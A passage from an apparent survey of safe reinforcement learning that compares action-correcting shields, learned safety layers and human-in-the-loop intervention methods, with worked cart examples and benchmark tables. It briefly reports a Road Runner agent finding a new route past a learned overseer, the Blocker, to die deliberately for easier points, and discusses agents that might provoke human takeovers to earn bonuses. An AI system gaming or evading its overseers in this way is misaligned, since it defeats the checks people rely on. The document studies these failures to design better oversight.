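As a critic improves, it has fewer failures to learn from. If an action has a 1% risk of failure, an agent can take it 299 times and still have a 5% chance of seeing no failure. A critic that learns only from recent episodes, like SQRL's, may then lower its risk estimates for dangerous actions because its buffer no longer contains any failures. Keeping old failures in the training data guards against this. Recovery RL does so by adding the agent's new experience to the buffer that already holds the recorded violations.

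## How do shields that correct actions affect learning?

A shield can block dangerous actions from the first step of training if someone supplies a model good enough to check them, whereas a safety critic first has to learn which actions are dangerous, usually from failures. But every correction a shield makes changes the data the agent learns from, and some learning algorithms handle this much better than others.

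*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2023) compares shields that guarantee safety both during and after training. Each relies on a check φ(s, a), which is 1 if action a can be proved safe in state s using the model and 0 otherwise. An action passes only if every state it can lead to is safe and has at least one action that also passes. An agent that starts with a passing action available will therefore always have one. The check may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

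### Replacement, projection and masking

Suppose a cart faces a shelf 2 metres away. Once a second it picks a speed between −2 and 2 metres per second, where negative speeds mean reversing. A speed passes the shield's check if the cart would cover at most half the remaining distance in the next second. The maximum is therefore now 1 metre per second, but the policy proposes 1.5.

Action replacement executes

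a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise.

The substitute ψ(s) can be a random safe action, here any speed from −2 to 1. It can also come from a person or from a fail-safe controller, which might stop the cart.

Action projection executes the nearest safe action:

argmin dist(a, â) over all â with φ(s, â) = 1.

The cart drives at exactly 1 metre per second.

Action masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. With discrete actions, it sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest, as SQRL does with its learned estimates. A masked DQN also takes the maximum in its learning target over safe actions only. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose squeezing the full range A into a safe range A_φ:

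ã = min A_φ + (a − min A) · (max A_φ − min A_φ) / (max A − min A).

The formula requires both ranges to have the same centre, so the cart's safe range must be −1 to 1, and the proposed 1.5 becomes 0.75. The cart can no longer reverse at full speed, even though that would be safe.

The three methods also explore differently. Projection turns every proposal between 1 and 2 into exactly 1, so the agent tries the edge of the safe set far more often than its interior. Random replacement spreads the rejected proposals evenly over the safe actions, while masking leaves exploration to the policy.

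### Where the safe set comes from

Some shields start from a rule in temporal logic, such as "never enter the loading bay until the gate has closed". A program converts the rule into an automaton, a small machine that tracks whether the gate has closed. The program then combines the automaton with a model of the environment and finds the situations from which the agent can still avoid breaking the rule. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues built an early shield of this kind in 2018. The construction takes time exponential in the number of states, which limits it to small, discrete problems.

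A control barrier function h(s) is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside it. Each action must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If h is the distance to the shelf and α(h) = h/2, the cart's speed may be at most half its distance per second, which is the rule in the example. (Krasowski and colleagues print the condition without the minus sign, which would force the cart to keep backing away.) For many physical systems this condition is linear in the action, so a computer can find the nearest safe action quickly. Finding a suitable h is harder, especially when obstacles move.

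Reachability analysis calculates every state an action could lead to under bounded disturbances. The most general version becomes impractical beyond about four state variables. Faster versions handle more variables but need safe sets with particular shapes. Predictive control instead searches for a short plan that ends in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If it finds no new plan, it continues with the last one.

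All of these methods need a model that allows for everything the real system can do, though it can be much simpler than the real system. If the floor is more slippery than the model permits, the cart may slide into the shelf after an approved action. An engineer can allow for more slipping, but then fewer actions pass the check. Sensor errors must also stay within known bounds. In traffic, designers often weaken the safety requirement so that unavoidable collisions caused by other drivers do not count.

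### What the learner records after a correction

Suppose the cart earns 1 point per metre driven forward. It proposes a speed of 1.5 metres per second, and projection reduces this to 1.0. After one second, the cart has earned 1 point and is 1 metre from the shelf. The learner can record this step in four ways. The penalty in this example is the squared difference between the proposed and corrected speeds, 0.25.

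| Record | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Own action | 1.5 | 1 |
| Own action with a penalty | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Executed action | 1.0 | 1 |
| Both, as two transitions | 1.5 and 1.0 | 0.75 and 1 |

The start and the next state are the same in every record.

Recording the action the agent proposed treats the shield as part of the environment, so proposing 1.5 moves the cart 1 metre. The learner then has no incentive to stop proposing 1.5, and the cart could crash if someone later removed the shield. A penalty discourages such proposals, but a heavy one may also keep the learner away from useful actions near the limit.

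When a shield reduces a proposed speed of 1.5 to 1.0, recording the executed speed gives a transition that is correct with or without the shield. This suits off-policy learners, because the outcome of a speed of 1.0 does not depend on whether the agent or the shield chose it. But the critic gets no data about 1.5, so its estimate for that speed remains a guess.

On-policy learners such as PPO assume that the current policy chose the recorded actions. If the policy proposes an unsafe speed nine times in ten and the shield replaces it each time, a batch of executed actions contains no unsafe speeds. PPO can learn which safe speeds are better, but nothing in the data directly lowers the probability of the unsafe ones.

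### The benchmark of five algorithms

Krasowski and colleagues tested the three corrections on a pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane. They used TD3, SAC, DQN, and PPO with both continuous and discrete actions, and trained each configuration with ten random seeds. No shielded agent ever violated the safety requirement, but the unshielded algorithms violated it during training on both tasks.

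On the quadrotor, replacement with random safe actions earned the most reward on average when the learners recorded their own actions. It also had the lowest intervention rate, the share of steps on which the shield changes the action. With SAC, for example, the trained agent needed a correction on 5% of steps under replacement and 52% under projection. For masking, the size of the safe range was measured instead of the intervention rate.

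Krasowski and colleagues observed that projection leaves the system at the edge of the safe set, where few actions are safe at the next step. After one projection, the cart is 1 metre from the shelf and its maximum speed has fallen to 0.5. A random safe speed would, on average, have left it further from the shelf.

The ranking differed between algorithms. With continuous PPO, projection (−0.31) scored better than random replacement (−0.39), and with TD3, masking (−0.16) scored better than either.

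The next table shows how the choice of record affected random replacement on the quadrotor. Each cell gives the trained policy's reward (closer to zero is better), followed by its intervention rate.

| Algorithm | Own action | With penalty | Executed action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 / 23% | −0.28 / 10% | −0.43 / 86% | −0.36 / 41% |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 / 2% | −0.11 / 0% | −0.42 / 82% | −0.38 / 32% |
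| TD3 | −0.19 / 12% | −0.21 / 13% | −0.18 / 7% | −0.21 / 6% |

When executed actions were recorded, both versions of PPO still depended on the shield for more than 80% of steps. TD3 did slightly better with executed actions than with its own actions. DQN's reward stayed between −0.05 and −0.07 regardless of which actions were recorded.

Penalties gave the best average results with both replacement and projection, and even a constant penalty helped. Krasowski and colleagues also report that executed actions helped learning under projection, on average over the five algorithms. The trained policies' scores split as they did under replacement, with TD3 improving from −0.25 to −0.21 and DQN from −0.09 to −0.06, while the two versions of PPO fell from −0.31 and −0.34 to −0.44.

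Both tasks reward the agent for staying close to a balanced position, which is also the safest position. This may be why the shielded agents with penalties earned more on average than the unshielded ones. Car racing would be a harder test because the best line runs close to the barrier.

### How projection erases gradient information

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) examines why learning through a projection can stall, and compares two designs. In the first, the projection is part of the environment, and the learner records the actions it proposed. In the second, the projection is the last layer of the policy, so the critic receives only safe actions and the learner calculates how a change in the proposed action would change the executed one.

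Both designs lose information because projection maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one. Markgraf and colleagues call this mapping action aliasing. Suppose the cart's action is a speed and a steering angle, the maximum speed is 1, and the best speed is 0.6 because a sharp turn is coming. Projection turns (1.5, 0.2), (1.2, 0.2) and (1.1, 0.2) all into (1.0, 0.2).

TD3 improves its policy by following the slope of the critic's value estimate. When the projection is part of the environment, all three proposals have the same true value. A perfect critic's estimate therefore doesn't change with speed across them, so the policy gets no signal to slow down.

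With the projection inside the policy, the critic can correctly estimate that slowing from 1.0 to 0.6 would help. But the update has to pass through the projection Φ:

∇θ π_safe(s) = ∇ₐΦ(s, a) · ∇θ π(s).

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters. The matrix ∇ₐΦ describes how the executed action responds to small changes in the proposal. In this example it is

[0 0; 0 1],

with speed in the first row and column and steering in the second. Changing the proposal from 1.5 to 1.4 leaves the executed speed at 1.0, so the zero cancels the critic's advice about speed. Only the steering improves. At a corner of the safe set, where several limits apply at once, the policy can lose its signal in several directions.

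The loss of gradient information is exact when the projection is inside the policy. If the projection is in the environment instead, the loss depends on the critic, and even an imperfect critic may give a useful gradient because it generalises from nearby safe actions. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected learning to suffer more with the projection inside the policy.

For some algorithms, the two designs produce the same updates. A2C, an on-policy actor-critic method, learns only the values of states and adjusts the probabilities of the actions its policy proposed. Neither calculation changes when the projection moves from the environment into the policy. The proof does not cover PPO or SAC, which add further modifications.

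### Restoring the lost signal

When the projection is treated as part of the environment, the critic's value estimates can stop increasing towards the safe set. The usual remedy is a penalty equal to a weight w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. A proposed action of 1.5 then receives a larger penalty than one of 1.2 because it is further from the safe set, so the critic's estimates increase towards the safe set again.

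When the projection is part of the policy, adding a penalty to the reward does not help because the zero in the matrix remains. Earlier work added the squared distance directly to the policy's training loss, which pulls the proposed action towards the edge of the safe set but does not account for corrections at later steps. Markgraf and colleagues train a second critic to predict all future penalties, and its gradient bypasses the projection. In their illustrations, the policy stopped at the edge with the direct loss but moved into the interior with the penalty critic.

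TD3 and A2C were tested on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, managing a building's energy use and steering past obstacles to a goal. Each configuration had seven training runs. Without remedies, TD3 did about equally well on the pendulum whether the projection was in the environment or inside the policy, but on the other three tasks it did clearly better with the projection in the environment. Several runs with the projection inside the policy failed to converge.

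With remedies, at least one version of the inside-the-policy design matched or beat the penalised environment design on every task. The penalty critic was the better remedy on the balancing and energy tasks, and the direct loss was better for navigation, where the best action usually lies at the edge of the safe set. These comparisons use the best of four penalty weights for each method, so they understate how hard it is to choose a weight. On the pendulum, large weights badly hurt the environment design.

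Putting the projection inside the policy also took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Putting it in the environment seems the better starting point for most projects, since this leaves the base algorithm unchanged and needs only a penalty to be competitive.

### Safety layers learned from data

Gal Dalal and colleagues proposed a projection in 2018 that learns its constraint from past experience. Zhang and colleagues, who rebuilt it for their comparison of safety critics, write it as:

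minimise ½‖a − π(s)‖² subject to c̄(s) + g(s)ᵀa ≤ δ.

The term c̄(s) is the part of the predicted cost that does not depend on the action, and a neural network g estimates how fast the cost rises with each component of the action. Because the constraint is linear, the solution is a single formula:

a* = π(s) − max(0, (c̄ + gᵀπ(s) − δ) / ‖g‖²) · g.

If the predicted cost is 0.2 per unit of speed and the threshold is 0.2, the formula reduces a speed of 1.5 to 1.0, as the earlier shield did. But if the network has wrongly learned a cost of 0.1 per unit, the formula leaves 1.5 unchanged. A learned layer doesn't need an engineer to supply a model, but without that model it loses the guarantee.

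Zhang and colleagues object that limiting the cost of the next step can come too late. A fast car close to an obstacle may have no action that avoids the crash. The Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), described earlier, therefore bases its repair steps on a critic for long-run cost, Q_c. Each step is

a ← a − (η/Z) ∇ₐ max(0, Q_c(s, a) − δ)

Z is the largest component of the gradient, so with η = 0.05 each step changes any component of the action by at most 0.05. Over the maximum of 20 steps, a component can change by at most 1, which is half of an action range from −1 to 1.

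They also point out that the nearest safe action may not be the best one. If the cart could swerve around the shelf at full speed, braking to 1.0 would be safe but slow. This is why USL also trains the policy with a penalty, 5·max(0, Q_c − δ), which has a slope outside the safe set, whereas projection alone would leave none there. The ant results described earlier fit this account, because the repair left far more steps unsafe without the penalty than with it.

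### Building a shield from samples

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate a model from samples instead of requiring a known one. For every action in every state, they calculate a confidence interval around the probability of each outcome. The shield then permits only behaviour that keeps the probability of breaking a temporal-logic rule below a limit, even if every true probability is at the worst point of its interval.

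In the earlier example, 15 of 100 recorded short trips failed, and relying on that 15% estimate led to failures on 6.7% of all trips, above the 5% limit. The 95% interval around the estimate runs from 8.7% to 23.5%, which includes the true rate of 20%. A shield based on the interval's upper end allows the short route on 21% of trips, and 4.3% of all trips fail, which is within the limit.

Over longer tasks, the agent has a budget for the probability of failure. With 5% left, it may take an action that leads to two equally likely states and continue with 8% in one and 2% in the other, since the average is still 5%. The policy chooses only among permitted options, so the shield works as a mask, and the actions PPO records are the ones the policy chose.

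Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every permitted policy is safe whenever the intervals contain the true probabilities. They also prove that the best permitted policy comes close to the best safe one as samples accumulate, provided that any simplified description of the states keeps enough information about the agent's history. Sampling alone cannot show that a failure is impossible. After 100 trips without a failure, the 95% interval for the failure probability still extends to 3.6%. The method therefore requires knowledge of which transitions can occur, or of the smallest probability any possible transition can have.

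The experiments tested the shields with PPO on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, using 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety probability, while shields built on point estimates often missed it at small and moderate sample sizes. Caution reduced reward when samples were few, and on a slippery version of Pacman the smallest samples were not enough to build a robust shield. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a high safety probability precisely.

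The samples came from a simulator in which the program could try every action in every state. On a real machine, collecting them would mean taking the dangerous actions the shield is supposed to prevent.

### RECREG and the risk of each step

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, combine temporal-logic rules with a learned backup policy. An action a passes at step t if

Pr(breaking the rule after taking a and then following the backup policy) < εₜ,

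and the backup policy acts otherwise. The thresholds ε₀, ε₁ and so on must add up to at most the total allowed risk ε. This prevents small risks from accumulating as they can under SQRL's fixed threshold.

Goodall and Belardinelli state that the total risk then stays within ε if the backup policy's own risk is below ε at the start. The theorem fails as stated because it does not add the backup policy's risk to the risk of the actions the shield permits. Suppose ε is 5%, the two steps have thresholds of 2.5% each, and leaving the dock carries an unavoidable risk of 4%. The shield rejects every proposal at the dock, so the backup policy drives out at a risk of 4%. The shield then permits an action with a risk of 2%, and the total is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.02, or about 5.9%. The guarantee holds if the thresholds and the backup policy's initial risk add up to at most ε.

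RECREG has three modes:

- **Exact.** The program knows the transition probabilities and can shield from the first episode.
- **Model-based.** It estimates the probabilities from counts. The proof requires visits to every action in every state on the order of (H/ε′)²·|S|, times a logarithm, where H is how many steps ahead the check looks, ε′ is the error allowed and |S| is the number of states. With H = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and 100 states, that is at least 100 million visits each.
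- **Model-free.** It learns the failure probabilities directly, and the guarantee applies only after they have converged.

All three modes assume that any action with too much risk shows that risk within H steps.

After a rejection, RECREG moves the value of the rejected action towards zero and updates the value of the executed action as usual. Like CPQ, it needs non-negative rewards, because otherwise zero would not count as a penalty. The reported returns on the media-streaming task are negative, so the convergence proof does not cover that task's rewards.

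The table compares the exact mode with ProbShield, an earlier method that, like the robust shield, divides its risk budget among the possible next states. Each cell gives the return, followed by the measured probability of staying safe.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 / 0.951 | −26.0 / 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.000 | 0.93 / 0.978 |
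| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3 / 0.997 | 19.0 / 0.985 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995 / 0.997 | 0.966 / 0.993 |

RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield on every task, although ProbShield permits a wider range of safe policies in theory. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to ProbShield's more complicated action space, which makes a good policy harder to learn. Each method fell short of the required safety on one task, by no more than its margin of error.

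Another version, for image-based tasks, uses Dreamer's learned model to predict violations. In the Atari game Seaquest, one rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. This version earned more reward than an augmented Lagrangian method and an earlier model-based shield, with a low violation rate. Its safety depends on the accuracy of the learned model, so it has no guarantee comparable to the exact mode's.

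## What do people do when they intervene in training?

People can recognise many dangers that no model or formal rule describes. During training, they can use this knowledge to block single actions, take control temporarily, or answer the agent's requests for help. The learner gets different data from each kind of intervention.

| Role | What the program stores | How it enters the update |
|---|---|---|
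| Blocking | The proposed action and whether the person blocked it | Penalty for the agent, and training data for a program that imitates the blocks |
| Taking over | The person's actions and their outcomes | Examples to imitate, replayed experience, or both |
| Answering a request | The state in which the agent asked, and the person's answer | Usually an example to imitate |

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

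In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person oversaw agents that were learning to play Atari games. At each step, the person saw the state of the game and the agent's proposed action. If the action looked catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty in place of its reward. The program recorded every state and proposed action, and whether the person had blocked the action.

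After about 4.5 hours the person left, and Saunders and colleagues used the labels to train a neural network, called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, with the game running at normal speed. Missing a catastrophe is worse than blocking a safe action, so they set the Blocker's threshold to catch as many catastrophes as possible while still letting the agent learn.

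In each game, the human overseer had one kind of catastrophe to prevent. In Pong, it was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on Level 1. The overseer could prevent each of these by changing the agent's action at the last moment, so no skill at the game was needed. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

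In Pong and Space Invaders, the overseen agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when Saunders and colleagues applied it to other agents, including one they had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

Results were worse in Road Runner, where the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but not to zero. If the agent dies at the right moment, it repeats part of Level 1, where it scores more easily than on Level 2. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It moved to the top right corner and waited there for the Coyote, the character that chases it. The Blocker presumably failed to prevent this because the position looks unlike the others, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then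 spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames. Retraining on the corrected labels cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001.

### Why a penalty was not enough

For comparison, other agents received the penalty, but nobody blocked their actions after human oversight ended. They caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without any oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to fall to zero in any of the games.

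Saunders and colleagues investigated why a blocked agent in Pong still attempted catastrophes. The agent attempted 0.012 per episode. The rate fell to 0.003 when they stopped the agent from learning any further, and to zero when they also made it always take its most probable action. With only the second change, the rate was 0.079, so continued learning was the main cause. The trained network's probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3, because new training overwrote what the network had learned about the penalty.

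The Pong agent used A3C, an on-policy algorithm without a replay buffer. Ray and colleagues argue that agents trained with such methods must keep experiencing unsafe events to keep learning about them, which fits this result well. It also means the Blocker has to stay in place for as long as the agent learns.

### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

C = t × ρ × N,

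where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

The factor ρ was small only because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes constantly. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid them and ρ had risen to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. The safer the agent is, the longer its overseer needs to collect examples. A good safety critic has a similar problem, because it runs out of failures to learn from.

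Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, would be harder still. Saunders and colleagues estimate that an agent of that time might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and that a person would need at least a year to watch them all. At the 0.8 seconds per observation measured in Pong, watching would take two and a half years without a break.

They suggest several ways to reduce the human effort required, including agents that learn from less data, agents that seek out catastrophes early, and calling on the person only when the agent is near danger. Data efficiency has improved a great deal since. Some of the 2026 robot experiments described below needed only 18,000 to 82,000 steps, although they also started from demonstrations.

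### What an imperfect blocker can guarantee

Blocking works with any learning algorithm if the program presents each block as an ordinary event in the environment. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a scheme in which a blocked agent observes that it has stayed where it was and received a large negative reward, which is −200 or lower in the example of a grid with lava pits. The agent gets no sign that a person was involved. It records the action it proposed, so even an on-policy method can use the data, as with the shields that count as part of the environment.

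Abel and colleagues also ask how well a person must know the task. Suppose the person's estimate of each action's long-run value is wrong by at most β, and the person blocks every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest. This rule never blocks the best action, because its estimate is at most β too low and any other action's is at most β too high. Every action the rule allows is at most 4β worse than the best one, or 4 points worse if the estimates are within 1 point of the truth.

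The paper states this bound for the agent's whole future, but the proof covers only one action followed by perfect behaviour. An agent that loses 4β at every step can end up 4β/(1 − γ) below the optimum, which is 400 points in this example if γ is 0.99.

### Why takeover methods use a replay buffer

A person who takes over a robot arm for several seconds chooses actions that the agent did not propose. PPO's correction for changed action probabilities does not work for these actions, because it requires the probability that the person would choose each one, which is unknown.

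Interventions also make measured costs misleading. Suppose a cart would crash on 20% of trips by itself, and an operator prevents nine in ten of those crashes. The crash rate in the batch is then 2%. If the limit is 5%, PPO-Lagrangian would lower the weight on cost, even though the policy alone would crash at four times the limit.

An off-policy critic avoids the first problem because it can learn from a stored transition no matter who chose the action. Most takeover methods that learn from rewards therefore store human actions in a replay buffer.

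### From HG-DAgger to HIL-SERL

In the earlier takeover methods, the policy only learns to copy a person's corrections, so it has little chance of becoming better than those corrections. In HG-DAgger (Michael Kelly and colleagues, 2019), the person decides when to take over. ThriftyDAgger (Ryan Hoque and colleagues, 2021) instead hands control to the person when the situation is unfamiliar or risky.

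HACO (2022) trains a critic on interventions and ignores the reward from the environment. PVP (2023) trains a critic to rate the person's action above the agent's. RLIF, by Jianlan Luo and colleagues, gives the agent a negative reward when a person steps in. The agent can therefore learn even from clumsy corrections, as long as the person steps in at sensible moments.

HIL-SERL, also by Luo and colleagues, combines takeovers with a task reward. All experience goes into the replay buffer, and the program copies human corrections into a second buffer that initially holds demonstrations. Each training batch draws equally from the two buffers, so even if the person controls only 10% of steps, human corrections and demonstrations make up about 55% of each batch.

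*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares most of these methods on a real robot arm. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded without human help after training. SiLRI is a 2025 method that also imitates corrections, more strongly in some states than in others.

| Method | Pressing a bell | Pushing a ball | Moving a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64 | 26 | 12 |
| HACO | 0 | 6 | 4 |
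| PVP (modified) | 100 | 32 | 34 |
| HIL-SERL | 98 | 36 | 16 |
| SiLRI | 100 | 46 | 66 |
| OHP-RL | 100 | 70 | 68 |

HACO's results suggest that interventions alone provide too little information about the goal when reward comes only at the end of a task. HG-DAgger performed better than HACO but much worse than the best methods that also learn from reward.

HIL-SERL takes a lot of the operator's time. In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), it reached an average success rate of 84% on five tasks, with a person controlling the robot for 54% of training steps. The methods had matching training budgets, which ranged from 29 minutes for inserting a USB plug to 131 minutes for transferring a ring. On that basis, the operator steered for about 15 minutes on the USB task and 51 minutes on the ring task.

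### What an intervention says about the agent's mistake

RLIF penalises the agent for whatever it was doing when the person stepped in, so the timing of interventions matters. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistent this timing is. Two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames, or over three seconds. RLIF can therefore penalise the same mistake at quite different steps.

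GAINS keeps the penalty but changes the critic. The agent loses 1 point on the step before an intervention and gains 10 for completing the task. Like COX-Q, GAINS uses truncated quantile critics. During training, the agent samples several actions and picks the one with the best average over the lower part of the predicted range of returns (up to the 70% point in the paper's example). If an action only sometimes brings a penalty, this rule gives more weight to the times when it does.

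On a simulated task of arranging boxes, GAINS reached a success rate of 94%, and its final policy had no safety violations. Without the cautious choice of actions, the success rate was 13% lower and training had 28 more violations on average. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS passed a 90% success rate within 35 to 60 minutes.

In the simulated tasks, people chose only when to intervene. The corrective actions came from expert policies that Zhang and colleagues had trained beforehand. They used GAINS itself to train the experts for arranging boxes and straightening a rope, the two tasks where GAINS had its clearest lead. All methods received the same corrections, but these may have suited GAINS best.

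*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied what makes people step in. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, in 24 training runs. The quality of the agent's latest action was nearly the same whether or not people intervened. They tended to intervene when the robot had made no progress for a while. Their corrections were worse than their demonstrations and often followed a different strategy from the one the robot finally learned, such as grasping an object from the other side.

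These results weaken the case for penalising the last action before an intervention. If a person intervenes after a robot has been stuck for three seconds, the mistake may have happened three seconds earlier. Q-OIL therefore gives the person's actions a bonus instead of penalising the agent's. The bonus encourages the agent to explore what the person did, and the agent learns from the task reward whether those actions were good.

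A bonus of this kind could teach the agent to get into trouble. Suppose completing the task earns 1, each human action earns a bonus of 0.1, and γ is 0.99. A takeover of 20 steps is then worth about 1.8, so provoking one pays better than success. Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. One learns only from the task reward. The other, which trains the policy, uses the target

r + bonus + γQ_task(s′, a′).

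The future value comes from the task critic, so the bonus raises the value of the person's action by 0.1 and is not passed back to the steps that led to the takeover. In tests without this separation, larger bonuses made performance worse.

On three real-robot tasks, Q-OIL had success rates 10% to 50% higher than the other methods and needed almost 30% less human effort. Only one person intervened, so it is unclear how much the reduction in effort depends on the operator.

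### Preferences and constraints from corrections

OHP-RL, the method of Mo and colleagues, stores both the person's action and the agent's proposal that it replaced. The critic learns only from the executed action, since nobody knows what the proposal would have led to. The policy has an extra loss:

β(s) · (distance to the person's action − distance to the rejected action).

Minimising this moves the policy towards the person's actions and away from those the person rejected. The weight β(s) is large where the critic rates the person's action above the current policy's, and it shrinks as that difference narrows.

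In one test on the sandbag task, the operator moved the arm to a generally safe area instead of back towards the goal. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. This matters for safety because people often just pull the robot away from danger in an emergency.

BEE, by Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, turns corrections into a constraint. It starts from a large pretrained robot model, which stays fixed and proposes actions, and trains a small policy to adjust them. A separate network predicts how a person would correct each proposal and how much such corrections vary in each dimension of the action. The policy must then satisfy

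(1/D) Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)²/σᵢ² ≤ ε,

where D is the number of dimensions, âᵢ is the predicted correction and σᵢ its spread. A Lagrange multiplier that varies with the state enforces this. Suppose an action consists of height, with a spread of 0.1, and rotation, with a spread of 0.5, and ε is 0.3. The policy may differ from the predicted correction by up to 0.08 in height alone or 0.39 in rotation alone. It stays close to the person where people are consistent and is freer where they are not.

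This has the same mathematical form as a CMDP, but the constraint measures distance from human behaviour rather than harm. BEE averaged 91% success on three real tasks and one simulated one, with a person in control for 30.5% of training steps. RLT, a similar method that replaces the model's proposal with the person's correction, averaged 57.5% success and 49% human control. HIL-SERL never succeeded on the two tasks where Zhao and colleagues tried it, even with a person in control over 90% of the time. It had to learn its policy from scratch, and a few dozen episodes were too few for tasks lasting up to a minute.

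### Programs that do the operator's job

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, argue that people spend most of their intervention time on robots that are stuck, not on robots that are in danger. Their program therefore watches for a lack of progress. It estimates a value V between 0 and 1 for how close the task is to completion, and calculates

R = (1 − V) Σ 0.9ⁱ (0.005 − ΔVᵢ)

over the last eight steps, where ΔVᵢ is the change in V that happened i steps ago. R is above zero when V has risen by less than 0.005 per step on average, with recent steps counting more. The program then searches a memory of earlier episodes for a similar situation that ended well, and a recovery policy steers the robot towards the state reached there. These recovery steps go into the replay buffer, as a person's corrections would.

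On five real tasks, people controlled 14.6% of steps with UniIntervene, compared with 34.3% with HIL-SERL, and average success rose from 81% to 88%. UniIntervene's memory and value estimates come from earlier recorded episodes and do not change during training. Deng and colleagues warn that it may be less reliable for kinds of failure its memory does not cover.

UniIntervene++ learns when to intervene while the robot trains. A Double DQN, a variant of DQN, chooses among three controllers:

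- the policy that is learning the task
- a controller that guides the arm back to a recorded successful path
- a program written for the task, which combines movements and gripper commands

Each call to either helper carries a small penalty, similar to DESTA's penalty for an intervention. A helper that works well could still keep the policy from ever practising, so the policy has to act alone at regular intervals. These periods become longer when the policy does well and shorter after safety failures.

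UniIntervene++ averaged a 90% success rate on five tasks, and a person controlled only 0.77% of training steps. The two helpers together controlled another 55%. On the ring task, the learning policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training.

### Where the human work goes

All of these figures for human effort count the steps during which a person steers. They leave out preparation and watching.

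| Method | Share of steps under human control | Other human work |
|---|---|---|
| UniIntervene | 14.6%, against 34.3% for HIL-SERL | Recorded earlier episodes, and standing by |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.77%, against 54.0% for HIL-SERL | Demonstrations, a program for each task, and standing by |
| BEE | 30.5%, against 49.0% for RLT | 200 to 900 demonstrations per task, 20 episodes of corrections, and signalling success by button on most tasks |

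Much of UniIntervene++'s success comes from the program written for each task. When Lin and colleagues removed this program, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. Without the path-following helper, success was still about 50%. An engineer writes the program before training, which replaces much of the operator's work during training. This is worthwhile if many robots will learn the same task, but not if each task is new.

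UniIntervene++ hardly reduces the need for people to watch the robot. They still have to be ready to stop it, mostly early in training, when the policy may enter unsafe states. On the ring task, a person steered for only about 24 seconds, but someone had to be ready for the whole 131 minutes. By the formula of Saunders and colleagues, which counts every observation a person checks, the method saves almost no human time. The automation mainly handles stuck robots, and the person is still responsible for preventing harm.

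The share of steps under human control also varies with the operator and the set-up. In a whiteboard-wiping task, HIL-SERL needed human control for 30.5% of steps in the UniIntervene experiments and 63.1% in the UniIntervene++ experiments, although both used the same model of robot arm. Reductions measured in different papers are therefore hard to compare. Within each paper, though, the operator steered less, and in most cases the robot also learned more.

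### Asking for help

A person can stop watching the agent only if it reliably requests help before something goes wrong. ThriftyDAgger requests help when a state is unfamiliar or risky. The person's response becomes another training example for the policy to imitate, so new examples come from the states where they are most useful.

Saunders and colleagues say that a program that decides when to call the overseer must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. It has to block the action itself or make sure that a person is watching. They suggest that the person could take a break while the agent stays in familiar areas and return when the agent is about to enter a new one, such as the next room in Montezuma's Revenge. In Road Runner, such a rule might have called the overseer back when the agent first moved to the top of the screen, since that position looked unlike the others.

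If the task can wait, the person does not have to be present, because the program can block an unfamiliar action and send it to someone to judge later. This would suit an agent that changes files on a computer, but not a car on a motorway, which cannot stop and wait for an answer.

### Learning despite interruptions

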